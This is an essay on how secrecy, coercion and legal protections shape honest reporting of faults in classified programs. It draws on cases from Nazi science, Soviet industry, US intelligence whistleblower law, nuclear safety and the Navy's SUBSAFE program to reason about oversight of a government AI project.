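From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German and, later, Austrian universities. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these dismissals to measure how much a research department depends on its people. The government did not dismiss the scientists for poor research, so Waldinger could compare departments that lost staff with departments that lost none. He also compared universities that Allied bombing had damaged with those it had missed.

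| Loss | Immediate fall in output | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | About 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of buildings | About 0.05 standard deviations | No |

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ in output. If output follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Losing star scientists did much more damage. Waldinger writes on an LSE blog that the departments that had lost people were still producing less almost 50 years later.

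Waldinger's study is the best designed of those on coercion, but it measures the loss of the people who left and provides little evidence about fear among those who stayed. Scientists in departments without dismissals also lived under the Nazis, so if fear lowered output equally everywhere, comparing departments would not detect it. The total damage to German science could therefore have been larger than the study's estimate.

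A government can also lose skilled people by never appointing them. Soviet managers needed KGB clearance to handle secret papers, and in 1972 the KGB in one Lithuanian city listed 79 people who held senior jobs despite compromising information in their files. Harrison found that only 3 of the 128 items against them concerned current suspicious behavior. Nearly all the rest were about their families, childhoods or things they had done at least twenty years earlier. Such information reveals little about a person's loyalty and nothing about competence. Harrison thinks these 79 people kept their jobs because the state had too few reliable people to do without them.

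### Speed, output and honest reporting

None of these studies set out to measure safety or candor, and a program's speed can be misleading about both. Suppose two laboratories each receive 12 serious error reports. One stops work for a month to investigate each report, and the other ignores them all and finishes a year earlier. The second laboratory would look better run to anyone who compared only completion dates. Hymans's table lists the Soviet bomb as one of seven quick successes, regardless of what happened to the workers at Mayak.

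Harrison also has figures that bear more directly on honesty. He examined 88 serious cases from the 1940s to the 1960s in which Soviet managers lied about meeting production targets to get bonuses and promotions. Nearly all of them had accomplices. The possible penalties were severe, and in some periods included death. But the Communist Party investigated its own members in secret before any trial, and it usually treated them leniently. Only four of the 88 cases led to expulsion from the party, two to a dismissal, and two to a prosecution. Harrison again attributes this leniency to the state's shortage of loyal, trained people.

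These managers therefore had little reason to fear punishment for concealment. The state was coercive enough to frighten honest officials, yet it tolerated false reports from managers it needed. But the 88 cases include only managers who were caught lying, so they cannot show how many others lied or whether engineers were more honest about faults.

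## Whistleblowers and staff surveys in classified work

Federal law lists the officials an American engineer may tell about a danger in a classified program, and it forbids her bosses to punish her for telling them. Nobody in Beria's bomb project had these rights. The American protections have grown since 1998, but they are weakest against the loss of a security clearance, which is the punishment that matters most in secret work.

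### Whom an employee may lawfully tell

Suppose the engineer whose scoring program counted 400 unanswered requests as refusals works for an American intelligence agency. She has told her director about the mistake, and he has done nothing.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* protects an employee who takes information to a supervisor in her chain of command, the head of the agency, the director of national intelligence or a member of a congressional intelligence committee. She may also tell an inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates the agency. She must reasonably believe that the information shows lawbreaking, abuse of authority, serious waste of money, mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

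The law protects a whistleblower even if her report turns out to be wrong. This avoids a problem in the laboratory game described earlier, where one version of the rules protected only employees whose reports an investigation had confirmed. Since 2022 the law has also covered disclosures that people make as part of their normal duties, which matters to someone whose job is to find faults.

Taking classified details to Congress requires more care. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, describes the procedure that Congress set up in 1998:

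1. She gives her complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she may contact the committees herself. But she must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and follow the head's directions for protecting the secrets.

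The complaint must be about an "urgent concern", such as a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity or a false statement to Congress. Differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify, and the protections against reprisal do not cover policy disputes or disagreements with management. An engineer who reports the 400 blanks is therefore fairly well protected, but a colleague who accepts the corrected results and thinks releasing the model is reckless may have no protection.

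The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 contained no specific protection against reprisal. President Obama added the first such protections in a 2012 directive, PPD-19, and Congress wrote them into law in 2014. Contractors did not get similar job protections until 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents to reporters in 2013, cited the lack of protection for contractors as a reason for going outside official channels.

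### A complaint that took nine months

The third step gives an agency's head a good deal of control over complaints about the agency, including complaints about the head. In May 2025 a whistleblower filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The acting inspector general decided that one allegation, that officials had withheld a report for political reasons, did not appear credible. She could not assess the other, that officials had failed to report a crime to the Justice Department.

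The whistleblower still wanted to go to Congress but needed directions from Gabbard's office for meeting the committees. The inspector general's office had asked for those directions "at least monthly" since June, according to a letter from the next inspector general that KRDO described. Congressional leaders first saw the complaint on February 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the whistleblower still had no directions, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

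Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing. It said the complaint contained so many classified details that it needed a long legal and security review, The Republic reported. Gabbard also said her acting general counsel had never told her the directions were outstanding. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed with the earlier doubts about the complaint's credibility.

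The complaint may well have been weak, but Congress created the direct route for complaints that an inspector general does not endorse, because an inspector general can be wrong. A sound warning about a dangerous AI model could be held up at the same stage, and a laboratory can train and deploy a new model in less than nine months.

In May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would require the inspector general to provide the directions within seven days, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden welcomed that change but objected that whistleblowers who fear retaliation would still have to let the agency's director see the details of their complaints. His amendment to add wider protections failed by nine votes to eight, with every Republican against it.

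### Losing a clearance

An agency that wants to get rid of an engineer who complains can suspend her security clearance instead of firing her, and she can't do her job without one.

Federal law forbids an agency to suspend or revoke the security clearance of an employee or contractor in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. But under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, workers cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year if the agency says it is investigating them. The head of the agency can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security.

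If the agency then revokes her clearance, she has 90 days to appeal within the same agency. She wins if her disclosure contributed to the decision, unless the agency shows that it would probably have done the same anyway. In judging this, the reviewers must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. In an ordinary federal whistleblower case, the agency would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof. If she wins, her compensatory damages are capped at $300,000.

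She can appeal again to the director of national intelligence. She can also ask for a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies, but ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* says that the intelligence inspector general alone decides whether to convene one. Under the 2012 directive, the agency had to consider the panel's recommendation but could reject it.

All of this can take years. A one-year suspension, 180 days for the inspector general to establish the facts and 270 days for an outside panel add up to 815 days, not counting gaps between them.

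Courts offer little help to employees who challenge clearance decisions as retaliation. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the executive branch decides who should have a security clearance. The FBI later revoked the clearance of an employee named Jason Lee, who had failed three polygraphs, and fired him because his job required one. Lee said the real reasons included his race and his protected speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* that *Egan* barred it from reviewing even those constitutional claims. In April 2026 another appeals court relied on *Egan* in ruling against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for discrimination complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

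The statutes also do not apply if the director of national intelligence or the director of the CIA uses a special power to dismiss someone in the interest of the United States, so long as the agency tells the intelligence committees within 30 days.

In the earlier formula, the engineer expected 50 points of good from reporting and 10 points of blame. If she rates the loss of her clearance, and with it her career, at 2,000 points, she should keep quiet once she thinks the risk of losing it is above 2%. A law that promises to restore her clearance after two or three years reduces the loss somewhat, but it helps her little if she expects the agency to win.

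### Contractors and "specific" dangers

Contractors would probably do much of the work on a government AI project, and their rights depend on which agency pays them. The *Armed Forces* title of the U.S. Code protects employees of Pentagon and NASA contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can complain to the agency's inspector general and sue if they get no relief within 210 days. A parallel law covers most other federal contractors. Neither law applies to intelligence work, and *Scope of subpart*, a federal procurement rule, excludes even disclosures about problems that a contractor's employee discovers while serving an intelligence agency. Those employees must rely on the intelligence statutes, which give them no comparable right to sue.

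Two engineers could discover the same fault in the same model and have different whistleblower rights because one works under a Pentagon contract and the other under an NSA contract. If the work is highly compartmented, an engineer may not be sure which rules apply to her, and asking a lawyer who lacks a clearance could reveal classified information.

The "substantial and specific" danger test is harder to meet for AI than for most technologies. A worker who sees a cracked pipe can say what will leak and who might be hurt, but the engineer with 400 unanswered requests knows only that nobody has tested the model properly. She could argue that this is mismanagement, which has been enough under the intelligence statutes since Congress removed the word "gross" in 2022, though the Pentagon contractor law still requires gross mismanagement. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes loosening the danger test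 for a government AI project, and some legislators have proposed separate protections for staff of private AI companies.

### The case for limits

None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to a reporter. The official reason is that a leak can do irreversible harm. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made this argument during the dispute over the Gabbard complaint, saying leaks "could significantly harm national security" (Nextgov, *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, 2026).

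Snowden's case supports both sides. He exposed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which a federal appeals court later held that Congress had never authorized. But the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programs of interest to foreign adversaries. An employee who sees one part of a program may also not know which details would identify a source or help an enemy. For example, a document describing how an AI model failed a safety test might show readers how to make the model help with an attack.

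This is a good argument for sending classified warnings to people with clearances, but a weak one for letting an agency control the route for warnings about itself. DeVine notes that people who trust the official channels are arguably more likely to use them, and that a lack of trust can lead to silence or leaks. If that is right, stronger protection against reprisal would help keep secrets.

### What federal employees report

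Evidence from staff is needed to tell whether employees do what the law allows. The largest surveys cover the ordinary civil service. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, compared surveys from 1992 and 2010 in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). About 42,000 people answered the 2010 survey, a response rate of 58%.

About 11% of the employees surveyed had seen wrongdoing in the past year, down from about 18% in 1992. In both years, roughly a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced retaliation or threats of it. These are employees' own accounts, and some may have mistaken a deserved bad review for retaliation. But people who had already quit or lost their jobs could not answer.

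The board also asked employees what would matter in deciding whether to report. They said that saving lives would matter more than punishment or reward, and that whether the agency would act on the report would matter more than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. In terms of the formula, raising the chance of a fix might produce more reports than lowering the chance of retaliation. However, people tend to act less bravely than they say they would.

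The government's general staff survey has a more direct question. In 2014 about 393,000 employees took part, or 47% of those invited, and about six in ten agreed that they could disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. The government canceled the 2025 survey.

Such surveys usually draw their samples from central personnel records, which leave out the CIA and the NSA. The best-known figures from inside the intelligence agencies come from an unpublished review by the intelligence inspector general's staff, which the Daily Beast described in 2018. The staff looked at 190 complaints of reprisal in six agencies and found that the agencies had sided with the whistleblower in one case, after 742 days. A success rate this low is hard to explain by weak complaints alone, because the Merit Systems Protection Board's survey suggests that retaliation is fairly common even in agencies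 with stronger protections. Many of the other complaints may still have had no merit.

### Differing professional opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, has one of the oldest dissent channels in the government. Since 1980 its staff have been able to file a "differing professional opinion" when they think a decision is wrong. A small panel, including someone the employee proposed, studies the question and advises a senior manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal to the head of the staff.

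The process forces managers to answer an objection in writing, but it can be very slow. In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to letting reactors run with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes, which keep radioactive water away from the turbines. In 2000 a tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York City. In 2001 the agency's outside advisers accepted letting reactors run with such cracks for the time being, but agreed that several of Hopenfeld's concerns needed more research.

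Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, got a quicker answer. In 2013 he argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show it would survive an earthquake on newly studied faults. The panel rejected his view in 2014, and so did the official who heard his appeal. Peck may have been wrong, so the rejections don't show that the process failed. But the public learned of the dispute only after the Associated Press obtained his filing.

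NRC staff ranked their agency the best large federal employer in 2007, 2009 and 2010, in rankings based on the general staff survey. Yet in an internal assessment of the dissent process, about three-quarters of those who had used it reportedly said they received lower performance ratings afterward. Few people file dissents, so that figure rests on few responses, and it does not show that dissenting caused the lower ratings. The two results can both be true because most employees never have to oppose their managers on a serious matter, and the agency-wide average mainly reflects their answers.

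In another NRC dispute, in 2012, two engineers, Richard Perkins and Lawrence Criscione, protested that the agency had withheld information on how a dam failure could flood the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. Perkins accused officials of labeling it as security information to hide it from the public. The agency's inspector general investigated Criscione for sending a letter containing restricted information to members of Congress, and prosecutors declined to charge him. Officials had a plausible reason for the label, since the information might help a saboteur, but they also had an interest in keeping the public from asking why the hazard had gone uncorrected for years.

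### The Hanford waste plant

The Hanford plutonium site still holds about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. The Energy Department hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, a manager at Bechtel's main subcontractor, URS, led research on the plant's unsolved technical problems. He worried that its mixing system would let heavy particles settle, which could trap flammable hydrogen or allow plutonium to collect and start a chain reaction.

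In the summer of 2010 the contractors were about to declare the mixing problem solved, a milestone tied to a multimillion-dollar fee. Tamosaitis presented a list of about 50 unresolved issues. Within days his managers removed him from the project, and he spent more than a year in a basement office with little to do. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Energy Department but can't give it orders.

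The board interviewed 45 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 it found the project's safety culture "flawed" and concluded that managers at the department and the contractors discouraged technical dissent, especially if it threatened the schedule or the budget. The energy secretary accepted the board's recommendations but disputed some of its findings.

The department's own safety office had reviewed the project in 2010 and reached a much milder conclusion. For a second review, published in January 2012, it brought in specialists who used interviews, observation and a survey. They found that many employees doubted they could openly challenge management. Conditions may have worsened between the two reviews, since employees had seen what happened to Tamosaitis. The second review's more thorough method probably also explains some of the difference.

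Tamosaitis was right that the mixing problem remained unsolved. In 2012, partly because of that problem, the department halted much of the construction on the part of the plant where the waste would be mixed. URS laid him off in 2013 and denied retaliating. An appeals court ruled the next year that he could take his claim to a jury, and in 2015 the company settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

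His right to a jury came from a law for nuclear workers. A separate Energy Department rule, *Protected conduct* (eCFR), lets contractors' employees complain to the department after reporting a danger to its officials, to Congress or to their employer. But the Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years.

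The waste plant was mostly unclassified, and nobody there faced prison. A career threat, a deadline and a large fee were enough to discourage people from raising concerns. Openness did help Tamosaitis afterward, because he could talk to reporters, testify in Congress and sue. An engineer with the same worry about a classified plant would have had to give up at least talking to reporters.

### Missile officers and perfect scores

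In January 2014, investigators looking into illegal drug use in the Air Force found text messages with answers to a test for nuclear missile officers. The officers worked at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, in underground posts from which they could launch Minuteman missiles. They took monthly tests on the missiles, launch procedures and the handling of codes. The investigators eventually suspected about 100 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews, of cheating or of knowing about it and not reporting it.

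The passing score was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers came to see any score below 100% as a failure. After visiting the missile bases, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that the demand for perfection had created "undue stress and fear". The Air Force's formal inquiry, published in March 2014, also blamed commanders who treated perfect scores as proof of good leadership. Nine of them lost their posts, and the wing's commander resigned.

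The Air Force promptly retested about 500 launch officers across its three missile bases, and all but 22 passed, so most knew the material well enough to pass honestly. Cheating mainly hid small gaps in their knowledge, which a monthly test should find so that instructors can correct them. The Air Force later began grading the tests as pass or fail.

Fear had raised the recorded scores and made them nearly useless to commanders, even though no officer risked prison for scoring 93%. Secrecy probably prolonged the problem, since no outside examiner could compare the crews' scores with their real ability. But similar cheating has happened in ordinary schools where teachers' jobs depended on test results.

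An earlier warning came in 2012 and 2013, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, talked to about 100 launch officers, guards and maintenance workers in small groups and gave them a confidential questionnaire. According to the Associated Press, the launch officers averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale on which 4 or more indicated burnout. The group was too small to represent the whole force, and burnout is a different problem from cheating, but the results suggested that the force had problems that its near-perfect test scores did not show.

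### Fear in the answers

A survey is unreliable when what it measures also affects who answers. Suppose a secret laboratory has 1,000 staff, and 300 of them fear retaliation. If 60 of the fearful staff and 420 of the others respond, the response rate is 48%, close to that of the government's general survey. But fearful staff make up only 12.5% of respondents, compared with 30% of all staff. If half of the fearful respondents also hide their fear, the survey will put the share of fearful staff at about 6%.

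Compartmentalization makes this worse, because a person's office, grade and length of service can identify them on a small team. Agencies often withhold results for very small groups to protect anonymity, but that can also hide a team whose manager frightens staff. Garbling the answers, as in the Bangladeshi factories, would reduce both problems.

The bias can also run the other way, because staff with a grievance may be the most eager to reply, particularly to a survey about retaliation. A low response rate alone does not show which bias is stronger. A director would learn more by comparing the answers with records, for example by checking whether teams that say they feel free to speak file error reports, and whether the people who filed them received worse ratings the following year.

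U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires more surveys of this kind. It mandates a yearly survey on whether intelligence staff think their agencies' analysis is objective. For two years, the NSA and four other intelligence organizations must also put questions about political bias to the people who produce intelligence, and ask whether those with concerns took them to an ombudsman or another appropriate office. The provision does not require the agencies to publish the answers.

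## Secret military programs with strong safety records

Some secret programs have better safety records than most open organizations. The strongest examples come from the US Navy, which classifies the design of its nuclear reactors and much of what its submarines do. Few of the people involved work under serious threat. The civilians can resign, and the sailors volunteered, although they can't leave before their enlistment ends. The Navy's record is therefore fairly direct evidence about safety in secret programs without much coercion.

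### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the office responsible for every reactor on an American warship, from design to disposal. It operates 97 reactors, and its small headquarters staff controls the laboratories, shipyards, suppliers and training sites that support them (Naval Reactors, 2025). The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* reports that the program has accumulated more than 7,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). In that time, no reactor accident has killed anyone at sea, according to WTOP's *America 250* (2026).

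Luck could account for some of this. Civilian nuclear power plants worldwide have had three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a navy would average about 1.2 accidents in 7,700 reactor-years and have nearly a one in three chance of having none. The comparison is rough, because naval reactors are much smaller and work under harder conditions.

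The Soviet navy is a better comparison because it also kept its reactors secret. Several of its submarines had fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak aboard the K-19 gave at least eight men lethal doses of radiation, and in 1985 an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok killed ten. The two navies were both secretive about their reactors but had very different safety records, so something other than secrecy probably mattered more.

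Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval nuclear program for three decades, may be one reason for its safety record. He required his representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and the captains of nuclear ships, to write to him regularly about their problems. This shortened the third step of the reporting chain, because bad news could reach him without passing through several layers of managers.

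Rickover was a harsh boss whose job interviews were notorious for humiliating candidates. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) quotes his motto about responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." His staff may have reported honestly for a different reason than Edmondson's nurses did. Several people wrote to him separately about the same work, so anyone who left out a problem risked having a colleague report it.

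The program did not depend entirely on Rickover's personality. A 1982 presidential order set the director's term at eight years, far longer than most admirals spend in one post. A director who approves a shortcut is therefore more likely to still be in charge when it causes trouble, though Admiral John Richardson left after about three years to become head of the Navy. The director's office also decides how to design and operate the reactors. He holds a second post in the Energy Department, so he does not answer only to people who want ships at sea.

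Admiral William Houston told a Senate subcommittee that, as director, he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself and had led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025 (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license naval reactors, but its experts have reviewed new designs.

### The Thresher and SUBSAFE

The reactor record excludes other fatal accidents on nuclear submarines. On April 10, 1963, the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy's best explanation, which Sullivan (2003) gave Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, involves the submarine's silver-brazed pipe joints. About 3,000 of them were exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At the submarine's last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of these joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition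 that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard, which suggests about 420 bad joints among the 3,000.

The Thresher went to sea anyway. One or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. As at Chernobyl, people had found and recorded a fault, but the process failed at the fourth step, acting on it.

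The Navy learned from the sinking of the submarine Thresher while keeping much of the investigation secret. A Navy court heard 120 witnesses, mostly behind closed doors, and the evidence filled twelve secret volumes, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and 54 days after the sinking it created a submarine safety program called SUBSAFE.

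SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and let a flooded submarine reach the surface. Other programs cover reactors, weapons and fires. For each part SUBSAFE covers, the builders must prove that the design, material, fabrication and testing meet the requirements. They can use only "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that somebody else can check. Even a perfect weld does not qualify without a record. Builders also cannot use estimates of how likely a part is to fail, because others usually cannot verify them.

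The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. An independent safety office audits both. Before a submarine's sea trials, the manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official must also discuss any dissenting opinions. A second review follows the trials. After that, anyone who works on a certified part must sign for the work and show that the part again meets the standard. The Sandia engineers who warned about older bombs had no comparable power to stop anything.

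By Sullivan's count, the United States lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost only the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines. *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, lists only three losses between the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, or about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have been expected to lose about eight more submarines by 2011, and the chance of losing at most one would be about 0.3%.

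Better navigation and newer designs would have prevented some losses even without SUBSAFE. The Scorpion is also weak evidence for the program, because the most likely cause of its loss was one of its own torpedoes, which SUBSAFE would not have prevented, although the Navy had shortened its overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections to get it back to sea quickly. The USS San Francisco is better evidence. In 2005 it hit an underwater mountain, which killed one man and wrecked its bow, but the hull held, the emergency system worked and the submarine got home under its own power.

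American submarines were about as secret before 1963 as after, so this comparison largely holds secrecy constant. It suggests that a secret program can become much safer without becoming more open, but not that secrecy helped.

### Audits inside a closed community

SUBSAFE shares lessons among the roughly 40,000 people who work on submarine safety, many of them at private companies. Each facility must report a significant problem to headquarters within 24 hours, with a first account of the cause. Reports then go to every organization that does SUBSAFE work. Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. These outside auditors can therefore see classified work without having to defend their own, and they take what they learn back to their own shipyards. Audits are meant to make submarines safer, and auditors do not evaluate individuals or assign blame.

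These arrangements did not prevent complacency. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that years of success had made people careless and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Until then, auditors had checked individual submarines but not the organizations responsible for them. Since 1986 they have audited every level of those organizations, including headquarters.

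The Navy began those reviews itself, but Sullivan says the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 gave them added impetus. The Navy still uses that accident in its yearly training. NASA, a mostly open agency, had to investigate Challenger in public, and a secret program benefited. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, a House committee asked Sullivan and the director of Naval Reactors how NASA should reorganize its safety work. NASA lost both shuttles despite being mostly open, so openness does not guarantee safety either.

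### Protected testimony after military accidents

After an aircraft accident, the US military separates the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. Suppose a mechanic left a wrench in an engine. If a safety investigator promises her confidentiality, the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) bars anyone from using her statement to discipline her or to decide a lawsuit. She has no such protection if she tells a legal investigator the same thing.

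The promise has limits. The investigator has to make it explicitly, record it, and offer it only to witnesses who would otherwise hold back. If a judge in a criminal trial finds that a defendant needs part of a protected statement to get a fair hearing, the military may release that part for limited use. In Congress, the leaders of the two armed services committees can read protected material during a briefing, but they can't take copies or share it with other members.

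The experiment with Bangladeshi garment workers makes it plausible that such promises produce more honest testimony. The Air Force believes they do, but it has no comparable group of accidents investigated without the promises.

The Air Force rules that encouraged people to talk about accidents also kept the lessons from many of the people who could use them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* reported in October 2024 that pilots regularly received full accounts of accidents, but aircraft mechanics never had. After a rise in maintenance-related accidents, the Air Force's chief of safety decided to give mechanics access if they took yearly training and signed a nondisclosure agreement. The moderator of a popular Facebook page for airmen suggested that the Air Force might be tired of news about accidents getting out and prompting questions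 from Congress, the press and the public. By February 2025, The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* had described the change as a clear gain for mechanics.

### Immunity for pilots

The civilian Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) publishes hazards while protecting the people who report them. It began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

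The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and punishes pilots, started a reporting program in 1975. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports the next year. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date, and destroys the original report, so it no longer has a record of who sent it.

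The pilot keeps the stamped strip as a kind of insurance. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

1. She broke the rule by accident.
2. The case does not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified to fly.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
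4. She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

In terms of the earlier formula, reporting a mistake lowers the penalty a pilot expects, whereas in a coerced program reporting usually raises it. The protection covers near misses but not accidents or deliberate rule-breaking.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000, for a total of over 2.3 million. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts based on these reports, about one for every 280. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can notify those who can fix it. After one alert, for example, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted warning that crews might miss in bad weather.

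The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is useful because of the details in its reports, which anyone can search in a public database. The number of reports doesn't measure danger, because it also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. ASRS is not a secret program, but it suggests that a secret one could hide the names of people who report faults and still share the faults with everyone who needs to know about them.

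### Cheating at the reactor school

In February 2014, a sailor at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, reported that instructors were cheating on their qualification exams. The cheating had gone on since at least 2007. According to *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014), sailors passed around a file with the answers to all five versions of a test and a tip about which version came next. The versions rotated in a predictable order, and the questions had barely changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes.

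Investigators implicated 78 sailors. Richardson, then the director, cleared 32 of them and removed 34 from the program, while ten remained under criminal investigation. He said nobody had ever operated the reactors unsafely. That may be true, but the exams were supposed to be one of his ways of checking. The sailors he interviewed described a stressful workplace and little risk of getting caught.

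The sailor who came forward had seen news reports about the missile officers who cheated at Malmstrom, and investigators concluded that the reports made him more worried about getting caught. If the Air Force had kept the Malmstrom cheating secret, the cheating at Charleston might have continued for longer. Rickover's direct letters and the personal interviews had not uncovered it, probably because nearly everyone who knew about it was taking part.

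### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

The most serious failure was at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls. For 32 years its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed the results of strength and toughness tests that the steel had failed. She did this for more than 240 batches, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The steel went into 30 submarines.

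SUBSAFE certification depends on written evidence, so it is vulnerable to falsified records. Auditors who compared Thomas's records with the requirements would have found no discrepancies. Retesting the metal itself would have been much more likely to reveal the problem. If half the castings were bad and a separate laboratory had retested ten chosen at random, the chance of missing the problem would have been about one in a thousand.

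An employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed altered test cards in May 2017. The company, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but suggested that fraud had not caused them, which hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). By early 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the risk, and it still has to monitor some of the parts.

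Neither fear nor secrecy seems to have been the main cause. The judge who sent Thomas to prison for 30 months called it "a crime of pride and ego". Bradken agreed to publish a detailed account of its mistakes in a trade magazine, so other foundries could learn from them even though the submarines are secret.

### Which features need a mature technology

These systems differ in how they treat people who make mistakes. Naval Reactors stresses personal responsibility, whereas ASRS offers pilots immunity. But they share several features, some of which would be easier than others to copy in a program with new technology.

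| Feature | Example | Does it need a mature technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Testimony to military safety investigators, pilots' reports to NASA | No |
| Technical authority separate from the schedule | SUBSAFE's approval of designs | Partly, because someone must know what standard to set |
| Reviewers from outside the team who have clearances | SUBSAFE auditors from other shipyards | Partly, because they need agreed requirements to check |
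| Managers who share the danger | Designers and senior managers aboard for sea trials | No, but it works only for dangers that would harm those managers |
| Certification from records that others can check | Weld and pressure tests | Yes |

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize La Porte's research on organizations with very few failures for relying on cases where the technology was well understood. La Porte and a colleague had written that the people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which had over 4,000 parts whose failure could contribute to losing the vehicle. NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Most programs have a main goal other than safety, but Dulac and colleagues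 also point out that safety was the main goal of several of the organizations La Porte's group studied, such as air traffic control.

SUBSAFE fits this criticism because engineers know what water pressure does to a pipe joint and can specify in advance which test a good joint will pass. Nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for a frontier AI model.

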